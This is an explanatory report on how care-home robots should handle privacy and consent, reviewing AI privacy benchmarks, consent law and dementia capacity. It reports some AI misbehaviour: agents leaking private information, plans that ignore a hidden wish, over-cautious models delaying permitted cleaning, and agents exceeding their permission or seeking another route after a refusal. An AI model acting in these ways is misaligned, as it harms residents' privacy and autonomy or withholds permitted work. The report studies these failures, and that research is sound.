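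Learning from the majority works worst for people with unusual wishes. Wu and colleagues' system averaged 97.6% accuracy for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. One participant happily shared data about health and travel but not about money or shopping, and the system predicted this person's choices no better than chance. When the suggestion from similar users was wrong, the language model still tended to follow it. In a care home, the unusual resident might be a woman who can't bear anyone entering at night because of something that once happened to her. A robot can reasonably use other people's answers to choose what to ask her first, but it shouldn't use them in place of her own.

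A robot may also learn a norm among friends and then apply it to strangers. People, too, have to judge whom a norm covers. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* reports an experiment in which 480 adults saw examples of people from invented groups breaking an invented rule. How widely they thought the rule applied depended on the examples, but also on what they already knew about such groups and on whether they expected norms to apply widely. An engineer has to build some such expectation into a robot. The cautious choice is to have the robot apply an objection widely until someone narrows it, but apply a permission only to the people who were there when the robot learned it.

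Suppose the resident jokes about her bad hip with an old friend every Thursday, and the robot joins in. The robot should not mention the hip when a new volunteer brings the tea.

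## How well do current AI models judge privacy in physical settings?

A robot that should keep quiet about a resident's hip in front of a new volunteer has to notice that the volunteer is there and understand why that matters. Its builder can leave such judgements to a language model, or to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and can direct a robot's actions. Researchers test how well models make these judgements using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 deal directly with privacy around robots. Models improve quickly, so each study's scores apply only to models from that time.

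### Models that always choose the private option

*Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with 450 Americans. The researchers used Nissenbaum's parameters to write 50 scenes in which a household robot sees or overhears something private, without mentioning privacy in any of them. The room varied between scenes, as did the people's ages and relationships, and whether the robot overheard a conversation or saw a document, a screen or a naked body.

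Each person read three scenes and answered 15 questions about each from the characters' point of view. One question was a rating of the scene's sensitivity from 1 to 10, and the other 14 were about what the robot should do, such as whether to tell people it had collected data and how long to keep it. People mostly wanted the more private option, even in scenes they found only slightly sensitive. They usually let the robot keep essential data for a limited time, but wanted it to delete everything immediately when they rated a scene 8 or higher.

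The ten models dated from 2024 and 2025. On the yes-or-no questions, six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, chose the more private option every time. All six had a micro F1 of 0.868, which looks good, but a macro F1 of 0.464, which looks very poor.

F1 combines precision (how often a model is right when it gives a certain answer) with recall (how many of the cases with that answer it finds). Micro F1 pools all the answers, and on yes-or-no questions it equals the share the model got right. Macro F1 works out a score for each answer separately and averages them, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. People chose the private option about 87% of the time, which gives:

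```
Private option:  precision 0.868, recall 1
                 F1 = 2 × 0.868 × 1 / (0.868 + 1) ≈ 0.93
Other option:    never chosen, so F1 = 0
Macro F1:        (0.93 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.46
```

A program that always answered "private", whatever the scene, would have tied with these six models, and none of the other four had a higher micro score. Such a program would make a poor care assistant because it would never tell a nurse that a resident had stopped drinking fluids.

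The models did worse on questions with three or more options, where the best micro score was 0.531. Their sensitivity ratings also differed from people's by an average of about three points. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because each model gave one answer per scene, while the 27 people who read it often disagreed with one another.

The researchers then gave the models each participant's scores from a questionnaire on privacy attitudes, which barely helped. Telling the models how sensitive the participant found the scene made them better at spotting the rare permissive answers, but also too permissive overall, and the average micro score fell by 16.5 percentage points.

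Showing the models an example of the person's own choices helped much more. They saw the person's full answers to one scene, along with the questionnaire scores and sensitivity ratings, and predicted the answers to the other two. The best macro score rose to 0.711, achieved by o3, but the micro scores hardly changed.

Much of this gain may come from copying. xAI's Grok 3 repeated the example's yes-or-no answers about 90% of the time. Copying works when two scenes call for the same treatment, but Sullivan and colleagues found that the example sometimes made Grok too permissive in the next scene. A resident who lets a robot tell others what she had for lunch may not want it to tell them about her incontinence.

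### Rooms described in text

In the scenes that Sullivan and colleagues wrote, the robot gave up nothing by choosing the private option. Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, also gave models tasks to carry out. Their benchmark, EAPrivacy, has more than 400 scenes. It describes each room in a formal planning notation that lists the objects and their locations, and most scenes add notes on what the robot sees and hears, such as "continuous speech". They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, some in more than one reasoning mode, making 16 versions in all.

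In the simplest of the four tiers, the model has to pick out a private object, such as a social security card, from the clutter on a piece of furniture. On average, the model versions found it 64% of the time among three other objects and 52% of the time among 30. Most of them took "sensitive" to mean dangerous or fragile and listed knives and glass cups. The notation caused part of the difficulty. With ten other objects, six versions found the private one 71% of the time when given the notation and 92% when given a plain list.

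Another tier keeps the task the same and changes the circumstances. For example, cleaning an office is fine when it is empty but not during a private meeting. Models chose from three actions, which human raters had judged appropriate, neutral and inappropriate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 59% correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 41% at its higher reasoning setting, and random guessing would get about 33%. When models chose wrongly, they tended to pick the neutral action rather than the inappropriate one, so many of their mistakes were mild. The published breakdown is consistent with a set of only 22 questions. If so, Gemini answered 13 correctly, and one more correct answer would have raised its score to 64%.

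The third tier tests whether a model respects an inferred wish that conflicts with an order. The robot sees someone hide an object and overhears why, for instance that it is a surprise gift. The robot is then told to move everything on the desk, and the model has to write a plan that leaves the object alone. The paper's summary reports that models put the task first in up to 86% of cases, but the full results range from 71% to 98%.

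GPT-5, at its higher setting, disturbed or revealed the private object in 78% of its own plans, but when the researchers offered it three possible actions instead, it avoided the harmful one every time. So the violation rates don't show that the models failed to recognise a secret. The plans were poor in other ways too. Most versions completed almost none of the task without a violation, and some tried to pick up objects underneath other things.

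Models did far better in the last tier, where safety should override privacy. In one scene, the robot hears a cry for help and sees erratic silhouettes behind a neighbour's window. The 16 versions chose the appropriate response over an inappropriate one 89% to 100% of the time, and GPT-5 made no mistakes. Some models recognised a problem but handled it badly. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested confronting a dangerous person instead of alerting security. GPT-4o mini returned a lost letter in a way that revealed its contents in public.

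But each scene in this tier contains a serious event, so a robot that always raised the alarm would probably do well. In the South Australian pilot, by contrast, the cameras reported thousands of emergencies that staff could not confirm. EAPrivacy doesn't measure how often a model overrides privacy for no good reason, which a care home would need to know.

### Rooms the model has to see and hear

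A real robot doesn't get a written list of what is in the room. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) introduced ImmersedPrivacy, a benchmark that uses simulated pictures, video and sound instead of text. The team, which included two of the EAPrivacy researchers, tested eight models, most released between December 2025 and March 2026. They ran four of these both with and without extended reasoning, so the paper counts 12 models.

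One framework divides privacy judgement into perception, awareness and action (termed "agentic alignment"). Suppose a robot carrying a glass of water walks in on someone washing behind a closed curtain. It may not have detected the curtain, which is a failure of perception. It may have detected the curtain without inferring that someone was washing, which is a failure of awareness. Or it may have inferred this and gone in anyway because its task was to deliver water, which is a failure of action. A better camera would help only with the failure of perception.

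To test whether models overlook private objects or fail to recognise them as private, researchers showed four models close-up pictures of a cluttered surface. They asked each model to list every item, then identify the sensitive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the private object off its list in 30% to 34% of cases, but usually recognised it as private when it did detect it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash missed the object in only about 15% of cases, but in another 28% to 38% it listed the object without flagging it as private.

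Five human evaluators found almost every private object in pictures taken from farther away. Most models needed to move closer, and then found about 80% of the objects. Moving closer is an awkward remedy for a robot in someone's bedroom, because it would have to get close enough to read a letter before it could recognize the letter as private.

When the social setting changed, Qwen3.5 scored highest, choosing the best action 65% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scene, which is close to the standing case, a robot is delivering water to a resident who is either waiting for it or on the phone. Nine out of ten models chose to talk to the resident in both situations.

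Other mistakes came from too much caution. In an empty office, several of the stronger models knocked or put off the cleaning when they could have just started. A builder therefore can't fix these models just by making them more cautious.

In the final tier, an instruction again conflicts with someone's wish, but the wish is easier to detect than in many real homes. In one scene, a man says that he doesn't want his visiting family to see a letter. Someone who doesn't know this later asks the robot to move everything. The model is shown three objects and has to select the two it may pick up. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly those two in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random choice, and no other model got above 30%. Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao picked up all three objects more than half the time. The researchers left GPT-5.4 out of this tier because it couldn't accept video input.

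Many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were failures to move everything it should have, so the other 49% of cases did not all involve giving away the secret. Of the objects it selected, 93% were fine to move, but it selected only 77% of those it should have moved. Trouble processing sound doesn't explain the results, because scores changed little or improved when the researchers replaced the sound with text.

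### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Shen and colleagues concluded that this often made privacy judgements worse, while Wang and colleagues found that it mostly helped models identify private objects and choose suitable actions. The table shows some of the models that both teams ran in two modes.

| Test | Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
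|---|---|---|---|
| **Best action when the setting changes (higher is better)** | | | |
| EAPrivacy, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 59% |
| EAPrivacy, 2025 | Qwen3-30B | 18% | 27% |
| ImmersedPrivacy, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 45% |
| ImmersedPrivacy, 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 56% | 65% |
| **Plans that violate an inferred wish (lower is better)** | | | |
| EAPrivacy, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 74% |
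| EAPrivacy, 2025 | Qwen3-30B | 78% | 98% |
| **Exactly the right objects selected (higher is better)** | | | |
| ImmersedPrivacy, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 51% |
| ImmersedPrivacy, 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 30% | 18% |

The two benchmarks' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, reasoning helped models choose a suitable action for the social setting, though some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. When an order conflicted with someone's wish, the effect of reasoning varied between models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons may focus on the explicit order and lose sight of the wish. That would fit the results for both Qwen models, which became more obedient, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improved slightly. The benchmarks disagree about finding private objects, where reasoning lowered the Gemini models' precision in the text version but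 helped most models with pictures.

Builders shouldn't assume that a reasoning mode makes a robot more discreet. Reasoning also takes time, during which the robot may be standing in a doorway with its camera on.

### Whose answers count as correct?

The right answers in EAPrivacy come from five PhD-level raters at one American university who were told to apply American norms. ImmersedPrivacy reuses their ratings of actions in changing settings, so its results there aren't independent of the earlier ones. The raters judged text descriptions, while the newer models had to interpret pictures and sound.

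With so few raters, small differences can decide which answer counts as correct. For a robot due to clean an office during a meeting, the raters gave rescheduling an average of 4.5 out of 5 and going to the door 4.25. A model choosing between the two would get no credit for going to the door. Some of the "wrong" answers behind the 65% figure are probably actions that few people would mind.

A larger group wouldn't necessarily agree on one answer. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the company Xdream Robotics, asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 home scenes. The scenes are about when to approach, comfort or leave someone alone, rather than about data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered under 16 personalities, and its most common answer matched a person's first choice 41% of the time. Always choosing the most popular human answer to each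 scene would have matched only 49% of the time. When the questionnaire repeated a scene, 56 of 99 people changed their first choice.

In 11.7% of cases, the model's most common answer was one the person had explicitly marked as inappropriate. This is probably the more useful figure for a care robot, since residents can live with a second-best choice more easily than with one they object to. The rate is still too high for a robot that visits bedrooms all day, because at ten visits a day it would make an unwelcome choice about once a day.

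None of these studies reports answers from people who live in care homes. Participants in the study by Sullivan and colleagues were 41 on average, though the oldest was 88, and they imagined a robot in a private home. ImmersedPrivacy's scenes take place in simulated homes, offices, restaurants and public venues, with no real robot. A care home would have to run its own test, with scenes that its residents and staff help write and judge.

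### Newer models and written house rules

The newest model in the ImmersedPrivacy results is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and its successors may do much better. Models improved quickly on an older test of keeping secrets in text. GPT-4 leaked them in 29% to 39% of cases, depending on the task, but in the results Shen and colleagues report, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 leaked none.

Tests of software agents suggest that the problem persists. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) measures how often agents share information that they should withhold under contextual integrity. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5% of tasks, and those on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software around the model. Nearly all of the agents completed their ordinary tasks. Repeating the tasks raised the share with at least one leak to between 46% and 54%.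 These agents handle files and messages rather than physical spaces, but robots also repeat their tasks, and one leak may be enough to do harm.

Robots may also run on much smaller models than these. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten small vision-language models used in robotics on 8,707 computer-generated household images. In each scene, the model chose between actions that favoured different values, such as safety, efficiency or privacy. The models tended to choose safety and fitting in with people's routines more often than privacy. This seems to contradict the finding that models always choose the private option. The results probably differ because privacy had to compete with other values here, as it does when a resident is thirsty and her roommate is washing.

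The small models also followed instructions poorly. When Han and colleagues told them to prioritise a value other than the one they already favoured, the models chose a matching action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Further training on such scenes raised one model's score from 18% to 78%, so small size doesn't rule out following such instructions. Without that training, though, a robot running on one of these models might ignore a household's instruction to put privacy first.

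Large recent models seem better at following a household's own rules. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark from November, gives a household robot a list of rules that hold all week. One experiment reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes to see whether models that had succeeded under the original rules would also succeed under the opposite ones. It tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found evidence that models can adjust to rules they are given. This is encouraging for a resident with unusual wishes, provided someone has written them down, but 11 episodes are too few to show how reliably a model would respect them.

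The most capable models usually run on a company's computers rather than on the robot. Sullivan and colleagues point out that using them may itself create privacy concerns. A robot that asks such a model whether it may look behind a curtain should therefore not send a picture of what is behind it.

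## When does a person's consent settle the matter?

A robot that can't tell whether it may enter a room can ask the people inside. If a resident says "come in", her consent can make the visit acceptable, while a model can only estimate whether she minds. But her consent must be valid. The usual conditions for valid consent come from settings like medical research, where someone asks once and waits for a considered answer, whereas a robot may need an answer ten times a day.

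### The conditions, tested at a bedroom door

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, point out that human-computer interaction researchers list nearly the same requirements and add that asking shouldn't be a burden. The person must also have capacity, the ability to make that particular decision at that time.

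Consent is informed only if the person knows at least who controls the data and what it will be used for. Asking "May I come in?" is not enough if the robot is also filming for its manufacturer, because people will answer as they would to a human visitor. The robot should mention anything it is doing that a human visitor wouldn't be, such as letting a remote operator look around.

Giving specific permission is harder than it sounds. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described AI agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more there than they were asked to do. A robot allowed into a bedroom to deliver water could likewise exceed its permission by tidying the letters on the bedside table.

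According to the study, agents are also designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. In a bedroom, that would undermine the resident's power to withdraw consent. If she sends the robot away and it comes back two minutes later, or asks the care worker for permission instead, it is treating her refusal as an obstacle. It should tell a member of staff that she still needs water, and stay away until she or the staff call it back.

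Better wording can't secure the other two conditions, voluntariness and capacity. They depend on the resident's situation and state of mind.

### Eight seconds to answer

Some voice assistants already ask for permission aloud. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, examined a feature of Amazon's Alexa that let outside companies request personal data mid-conversation. In Amazon's sample dialogue, a user asks for a taxi, and Alexa asks whether the taxi service may have the user's name, location and phone number. The user can answer "I approve" or "no".

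When Alexa asked for consent, by default it prompted users again if they hadn't replied within eight seconds. Refusing would probably end the conversation, so a user who had already said where she was going had a reason to agree. The request didn't say who had developed the service, and it left the service to explain why it wanted the data. Users could not withdraw consent by voice, and the outside company's speech sounded exactly like Alexa's.

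A care robot with the same design would do worse, since many residents need longer than eight seconds to reply. A care robot should give them more time, treat silence as a refusal, and accept "stop" as readily as "yes". It also has to identify who answered. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier work that found high error rates when voice assistants tried to recognise particular people.

In the 2023 study, eight experts from research, industry and policy rated 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. They broadly agreed on seven, including a clear statement of agreement, an explanation of how to withdraw, and a voice command for doing so. They were much less supportive of asking users to renew consent regularly, which one expert expected to lead to "lack of attention".

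In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, a survey of older people by Berridge, Porwal and colleagues, 94% of respondents rated being able to pause a device as very or extremely important, and 88% said the same about controlling when a video robot is on. Only 67% gave that rating to having their main supporter check whether they had changed their mind. Builders should provide a pause button before adding more questions, because the button doesn't interrupt people when they don't need it.

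### What repeated questions do to the answers

The best evidence on prompt fatigue comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company had 1,053 paid testers use the assistant and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

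The testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had few consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither point explains why testers did worse as the number of requests grew.

Users of the same assistant rejected 39% of the plans it proposed and 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that a resident might give more thought to one conversation about the day's errands than to a question at every step, although users may just have had more to disagree with in a plan.

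The comparison with programming is limited because only the resident can decide whether she wants company, and no program can agree on her behalf. Another program can check for the user whether a command will delete a database because that is a matter of fact.

Users who are tired of prompts also tend to grant more access than they need to. Of the 16 people in the user study in *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. When the researchers' system offered permissions with limits, people chose a limited permission 3.5 times as often. A resident who is tired of being asked should likewise be able to give a limited permission, such as "yes, for water in the mornings", so that she doesn't have to choose between repeated questions and unlimited access.

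Standing consent with conditions didn't solve the problem in Yan's experiment. One group of participants approved or denied every action, a second decided only the cases that an AI model passed to them, and a third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The first group blocked 60% of these, the second 54% and the rule-writers 40%.

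The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the assistant then asked about an action nobody had requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. They let it read private messages in 17 of 23 cases, compared with 12 of 34 in the first group. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-writers saw only the requests their own rules sent them, and some of them joined after random assignment had ended.

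| When the person agrees | What it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at installation | Facts that stay the same, such as whether the robot can store images | The robot or the person changes |
| In advance, with conditions | Routine errands, such as water at ten if nobody is washing | People put off the decision |
| At the moment | Entry during something private | Fatigue, haste, or the wrong person answers |

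### Capacity for which decision?

Someone with dementia may be able to make some decisions but not others. Clinicians often assess four abilities, which *Ethics Guideline Development for Neuroscience Research involving Patients with Mental Illness* lists as understanding, appreciation, rationality and communicating a choice. A resident might manage all four for "May I bring your water in?" but not for "May the manufacturer keep pictures of your room for three years?" The first question is about something in front of her and doesn't require her to remember anything.

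Asking permission when the robot needs it may therefore suit people with dementia better than a form at installation, even though such requests tire programmers. Letting people try the robot first could also help. The systematic review *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* includes a study in which trying out the research seemed to improve people's capacity to consent, including people with dementia. Ten of them refused to continue after trying it, so the tryout also gave them a real chance to say no.

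Forgetting a decision doesn't always cancel it. *Participation of persons living with dementia in research* describes a man who sometimes seemed to confuse his research interview with a memory test. The researchers still considered his agreement valid because he had happily told his daughter that he was going to take part, and he thanked the interviewer afterwards. But the interviewer was sitting with him and could stop if he became uneasy. A resident has no such safeguard when a robot keeps recording for months after they have forgotten agreeing to it.

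### NHS England's procedure, step by step

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, set out what staff should do when a patient's capacity is in doubt. They cover NHS-funded mental health wards, including wards for older adults, so they don't apply to ordinary care homes, but a home could follow the same steps:

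1. Decide separately for each patient, and never use a device as a "blanket approach" for a whole ward.
2. Explain what the device does and what happens to the data, in a form that suits the patient.
3. If her capacity fluctuates, assess it "at the material time", when she faces the decision.
4. If she has capacity, ask for her consent.
5. If she lacks it and the device is still the most appropriate, effective and proportionate option, ask someone with legal authority. This can be a person with parental responsibility, someone who holds a lasting power of attorney for her, or a health and welfare deputy whom a court has appointed.
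6. If there is no such person, make a best-interests decision with her family, carers or an advocate, and record how you reached it.
7. Reassess her if her condition changes. If she regains capacity, get her own consent before continuing.

A daughter can't consent at step 5 just because she is the patient's daughter. Without legal authority, she can only contribute to the best-interests decision at step 6. The Illinois camera law, by contrast, lets an adult child sign in some circumstances.

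When a care robot needs a resident's consent, it can be unclear what counts as a single decision. If the decision is whether to include the robot in her care plan, staff can assess her capacity once and review it later. If every entry is a new decision, they would have to assess her ten times a day, which no ward could do. A workable compromise is for staff to formally assess her capacity to consent to the overall arrangement, especially recording and sharing, and to let her accept or refuse each visit. A resident who is clear-headed in the morning and confused by evening should decide in the morning how the robot should behave in the evening.

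Staff must record the reason for using the device, the date of the next review and how to withdraw consent, and give the patient or her representative a copy. Using her data for anything other than her care requires informed consent or another lawful basis, such as a court order.

The mental health network NSUN calls the principles unenforceable because hospital trusts have no obligation to follow them and face no consequences if they don't. It also objects that patients are left to challenge unlawful care themselves. The criticism of the document is fair. The laws behind it, including the Mental Capacity Act and the Human Rights Act, do bind hospitals, but enforcement is the weak point. The Essex trust changed its policy on Oxevision cameras after the ombudsman upheld one patient's complaint. A person with advanced dementia is unlikely to complain, so somebody else, such as an inspector,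 would need to check the dated capacity assessments.

### Reading a refusal from behaviour

When someone with dementia can't give full consent, researchers look for assent, a sign of willingness, and dissent, a refusal in words or behaviour. Assent doesn't replace consent. According to *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a surrogate must still agree before a person who lacks capacity can join a study.

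*Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* describes a Swedish study in which researchers filmed caregivers helping people with dementia to move. The researchers asked each person for assent close to the time of every video and gave them time to respond. They left out anyone whose wishes were unclear or who seemed displeased or more agitated. A physiotherapist experienced in dementia care watched for signs of distress.

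None of the participants in *The Impact of Implementing a Namaste Care Intervention in UK Care Homes* had the capacity to consent. For each participant, the researchers consulted a relative or someone else who knew the person well but had no connection to the care or research team. They also went by the person's own words and behaviour throughout the study. A care home could consult the same kind of independent adviser about a robot, since both the home and the robot's manufacturer have an interest in getting permission.

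Signs of distress can be subtle. Canadian guidelines quoted in *A Tale of Two Capacities* count embarrassment and anxiety as distress. Even the researchers surveyed in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* found fluctuating capacity difficult to manage, both practically and ethically.

All these methods rely on people who can interpret a frown, preferably people who know the person frowning. A robot would need to watch her face closely to do the same, and she might not want that. It would also do more harm by mistaking frightened stillness for agreement and staying than by mistaking a grimace of pain for a refusal, because it would then leave and tell a nurse, who may discover the pain. The robot should therefore leave at any plausible sign of distress, but never treat a calm face as permission for something new. Staff should go with it on its first visits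 and interpret her reactions themselves.

Researchers can leave a person out of a study if her wishes are unclear. A care home can decide not to use a robot with her, but it must still provide her care, such as bringing her water.

### Parents and their children

Relatives often take part in these decisions and may want something different. In *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) separately interviewed ten American women who received home-delivered meals from Meals on Wheels and one adult child of each. Only one mother was open to a web camera in her home, compared with seven of the children. Three mothers and six children were open to motion sensors, and six mothers and seven children to location tracking. Whenever a pair disagreed, the child favoured the device.

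All ten mothers correctly explained how the devices worked, though their children had all thought they wouldn't understand. The study had recruited only women without signs of dementia. Nine of the children were confident of persuading their mother (one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted"), and seven didn't think it important for her to understand fully.

Three adult children who were already considering a camera insisted that it wouldn't affect their mothers' privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed it. Some of the women wanted to keep a romance private, and one mentioned taking forbidden food from the refrigerator. A daughter who mainly worries about falls may not think of either concern.

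A daughter may have good reasons for persuading her mother to accept a care robot, and persuasion is not coercion. But if the mother agrees without understanding the device, or because she thinks her daughter has already decided, she has not given free and informed consent. The conversation may also never happen. Berridge (2024) reports that caregivers are reluctant to involve people with dementia because the discussion is difficult, especially if they disagree. A care home should have someone other than the relative explain the robot to the resident and ask for her consent in private.

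### Deciding before dementia advances

Asking people early what they would accept can reduce a proxy's guesswork. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) tested Let's Talk Tech, a website that a person with mild Alzheimer's disease completes with a care partner. It covers location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and companion robots that talk. For each technology, the pair read about and discuss the risks and benefits, then record whether the person with dementia wants it, doesn't want it, or would accept it on certain conditions. The website also offers alternatives, and users can change their answers later.

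Of the 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 finished, and more than 90% of participants found the information balanced. All but one of the pairs were couples, so the study provides little evidence about mothers and daughters who disagree. It also didn't test whether anyone followed the recorded wishes years later. Other carers would need to see those wishes before they could follow them. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) has since examined who people want to share their reports with and whether clinicians want to receive them.

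A recorded wish can conflict with a present one. Suppose a woman wrote at 75 that a robot could check on her at night, but at 82 the robot terrifies her. She was better informed when she agreed, but that consent doesn't make her less afraid now. If she were refusing certain medical treatments, she might die if her refusal were followed. But a person can do the night checks instead, so the robot should stay out.

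The decision is harder if she once refused all robots but now smiles at the one in the lounge, because her proxy has to consider why she refused. She may have changed her mind if she disliked the idea of a machine for company, but if she didn't want anyone recording her, a smile is no reason to think she now accepts it. The proxy could let the robot keep her company but refuse any recording.

### Who else has to agree, and can they refuse?

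Consent covers only the person who gives it. A resident who asks a robot for water can let it record her own voice, but she can't consent for her roommate, a care worker or a visitor. If one of them refuses, the robot can usually still deliver the water without recording. A visitor can also ask staff to keep the robot out until she leaves, which works better than a consent form at the front door.

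The care worker can't easily refuse. Under the GDPR, consent is not a valid basis for using someone's data when there is a clear imbalance of power, as there usually is between employer and employee. Seymour and colleagues quote British regulators' guidance that asking for consent is "misleading and inherently unfair" if the organisation would use the data anyway. A home that intends to send the robot in regardless should tell staff what the robot senses, negotiate limits with them as a group, and rule out using the data to judge their work, rather than ask them to sign consent forms. Individual consent can still work for optional uses, such as appearing in a training video, if nobody suffers for declining.

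Residents depend on the home too, but the home can make sure they lose little by refusing the robot. In a dementia trial, *Maintenance Cognitive Stimulation Therapy (CST) for dementia*, researchers told participants that refusing would not disadvantage them. A care home could check whether the same is true of its robot by comparing how long residents with and without it wait for a drink. The waits are likely to differ if the home has cut a care assistant's shift because the robot now carries the water. NHS England, like CQC, rules out using technology to make up for low staffing.

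### What a signature can't cover

Valid consent can make many things acceptable that would otherwise be wrong. A resident may let the robot enter without knocking, watch her while she exercises, or send her son a video of her birthday. These are her own affairs, she can picture what will happen, and she can stop it next time.

A resident can't foresee every later use of the data. Berridge (2021) lists, among the risks of monitoring technology, insurers raising premiums or denying coverage after data reveal that someone ignores medical advice or does something risky. A resident who lets the robot count her drinks so that a nurse can help her has not agreed to insurers using the count this way, even if her consent form mentions "partners" and "related purposes".

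Seymour and colleagues explain that a blanket yes to future requests does not meet the GDPR's standard for consent, because the person can't know who will ask or why. Existing tools let people refuse tracking in advance. It makes sense for a robot, too, to accept advance refusals but not blanket consent. A resident who refuses too much loses some convenience and can change her mind, but if she agrees to too much, she may never get the data back.

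Her consent doesn't release anyone else from their duties either. The manufacturer must still keep intruders out of the robot, and staff must still answer its alerts. A proxy can consent to even less than she can, because a proxy must protect her interests and wishes, and it is hard to see how selling pictures of her bathing could serve either.

Asking about each use separately helps prevent consent to one from being treated as consent to another. The review of consent with impaired capacity describes a Spanish Alzheimer's centre whose form had a separate box for each research programme, such as brain scans or genetics. A care robot's form could likewise have separate boxes for entry, observation, recording, sharing and inference, all initially unticked. If an update later let the robot estimate a resident's mood from the way she walks, her earlier agreement to let it see her walking would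 not cover this. The home should leave the new function off until someone has explained it to her and she, or whoever is authorised to decide for her, has agreed.

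## How should a robot decide whether to act, ask or stay out?

A consent form with separate boxes shows what a resident has agreed to, but a robot at her door also has to account for what is happening inside. Written rules, learned norms and consent can each settle some of these cases, and because they fail in different ways, a builder can use one to catch errors in another.

| | What it needs | How it fails | Who can contest it |
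|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Someone who foresaw the situation, and facts the robot can check | A case nobody foresaw, or a missing fact | Anyone who can read it, even before the robot arrives |
| Learned norm | Data about what people do or accept | It copies bad habits and misjudges unusual people | Almost nobody, unless someone puts it into words |
| Explicit consent | A person who understands the request and is free to refuse | Fatigue, pressure, or an answer from the wrong person | The person who gave it, by withdrawing it |

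The last column is the best guide to which should take priority when they conflict. A resident can object to a sentence on a list or take back her own agreement, but she can't easily object to a pattern inside a trained model. A robot should therefore never do something intrusive based on a learned norm alone.

### A combined procedure

One workable order is:

1. Check the fixed prohibitions. If one applies, the robot doesn't act.
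2. Check whether everyone whose agreement the act needs has validly given it, and whether their conditions hold today.
3. Check learned norms for a reason to do less than the permission allows, or to ask again.
4. Choose whether to act, ask or stay out. Acting is an option only if step 2 found a permission.
5. Pick the least intrusive way of doing the errand.
6. Log the decision in as little detail as possible.

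The robot goes through the list separately for entry, observation, recording, sharing and inference. Emergencies need their own procedure because the person may be unable to answer.

The robot should check prohibitions before consent, so that a hurried yes at the door can't cancel them. If a resident wants to lift a prohibition that protects only her, staff can talk it through with her and change the list, but she can't lift one that protects her roommate.

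At step 3, learned norms can only make the robot more careful. If a resident has agreed to water at ten every morning, but the robot has noticed that she talks quietly with her daughter on Thursdays, it can ask on Thursdays whether to come back later.

A robot that is refused entry should still try to complete its errand. One household rule in *LUDIUS* requires the robot to knock and get permission before it enters a closed private room. If it is sent to ask someone inside about dinner and that person won't let it in, it has to ask from the doorway. It fails the test if it enters without permission or gives up.

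### When is it worth asking?

When a robot has permission and no prohibition applies, it must still decide how sure to be that a visit is welcome before it goes in without asking. Horvitz worked out an answer for office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The program LookOut read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It opened the calendar if the probability was high, did nothing if it was low, and asked if it was in between. The two cut-offs depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user.

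The same reasoning fits a robot. Let p be the chance that an act is acceptable, B its benefit if it is, H the harm if it is unwelcome, and c the cost of asking. If people's answers are reliable, the options have these expected values:

```
act:       pB − (1 − p)H
ask:       pB − c
stay out:  0
```

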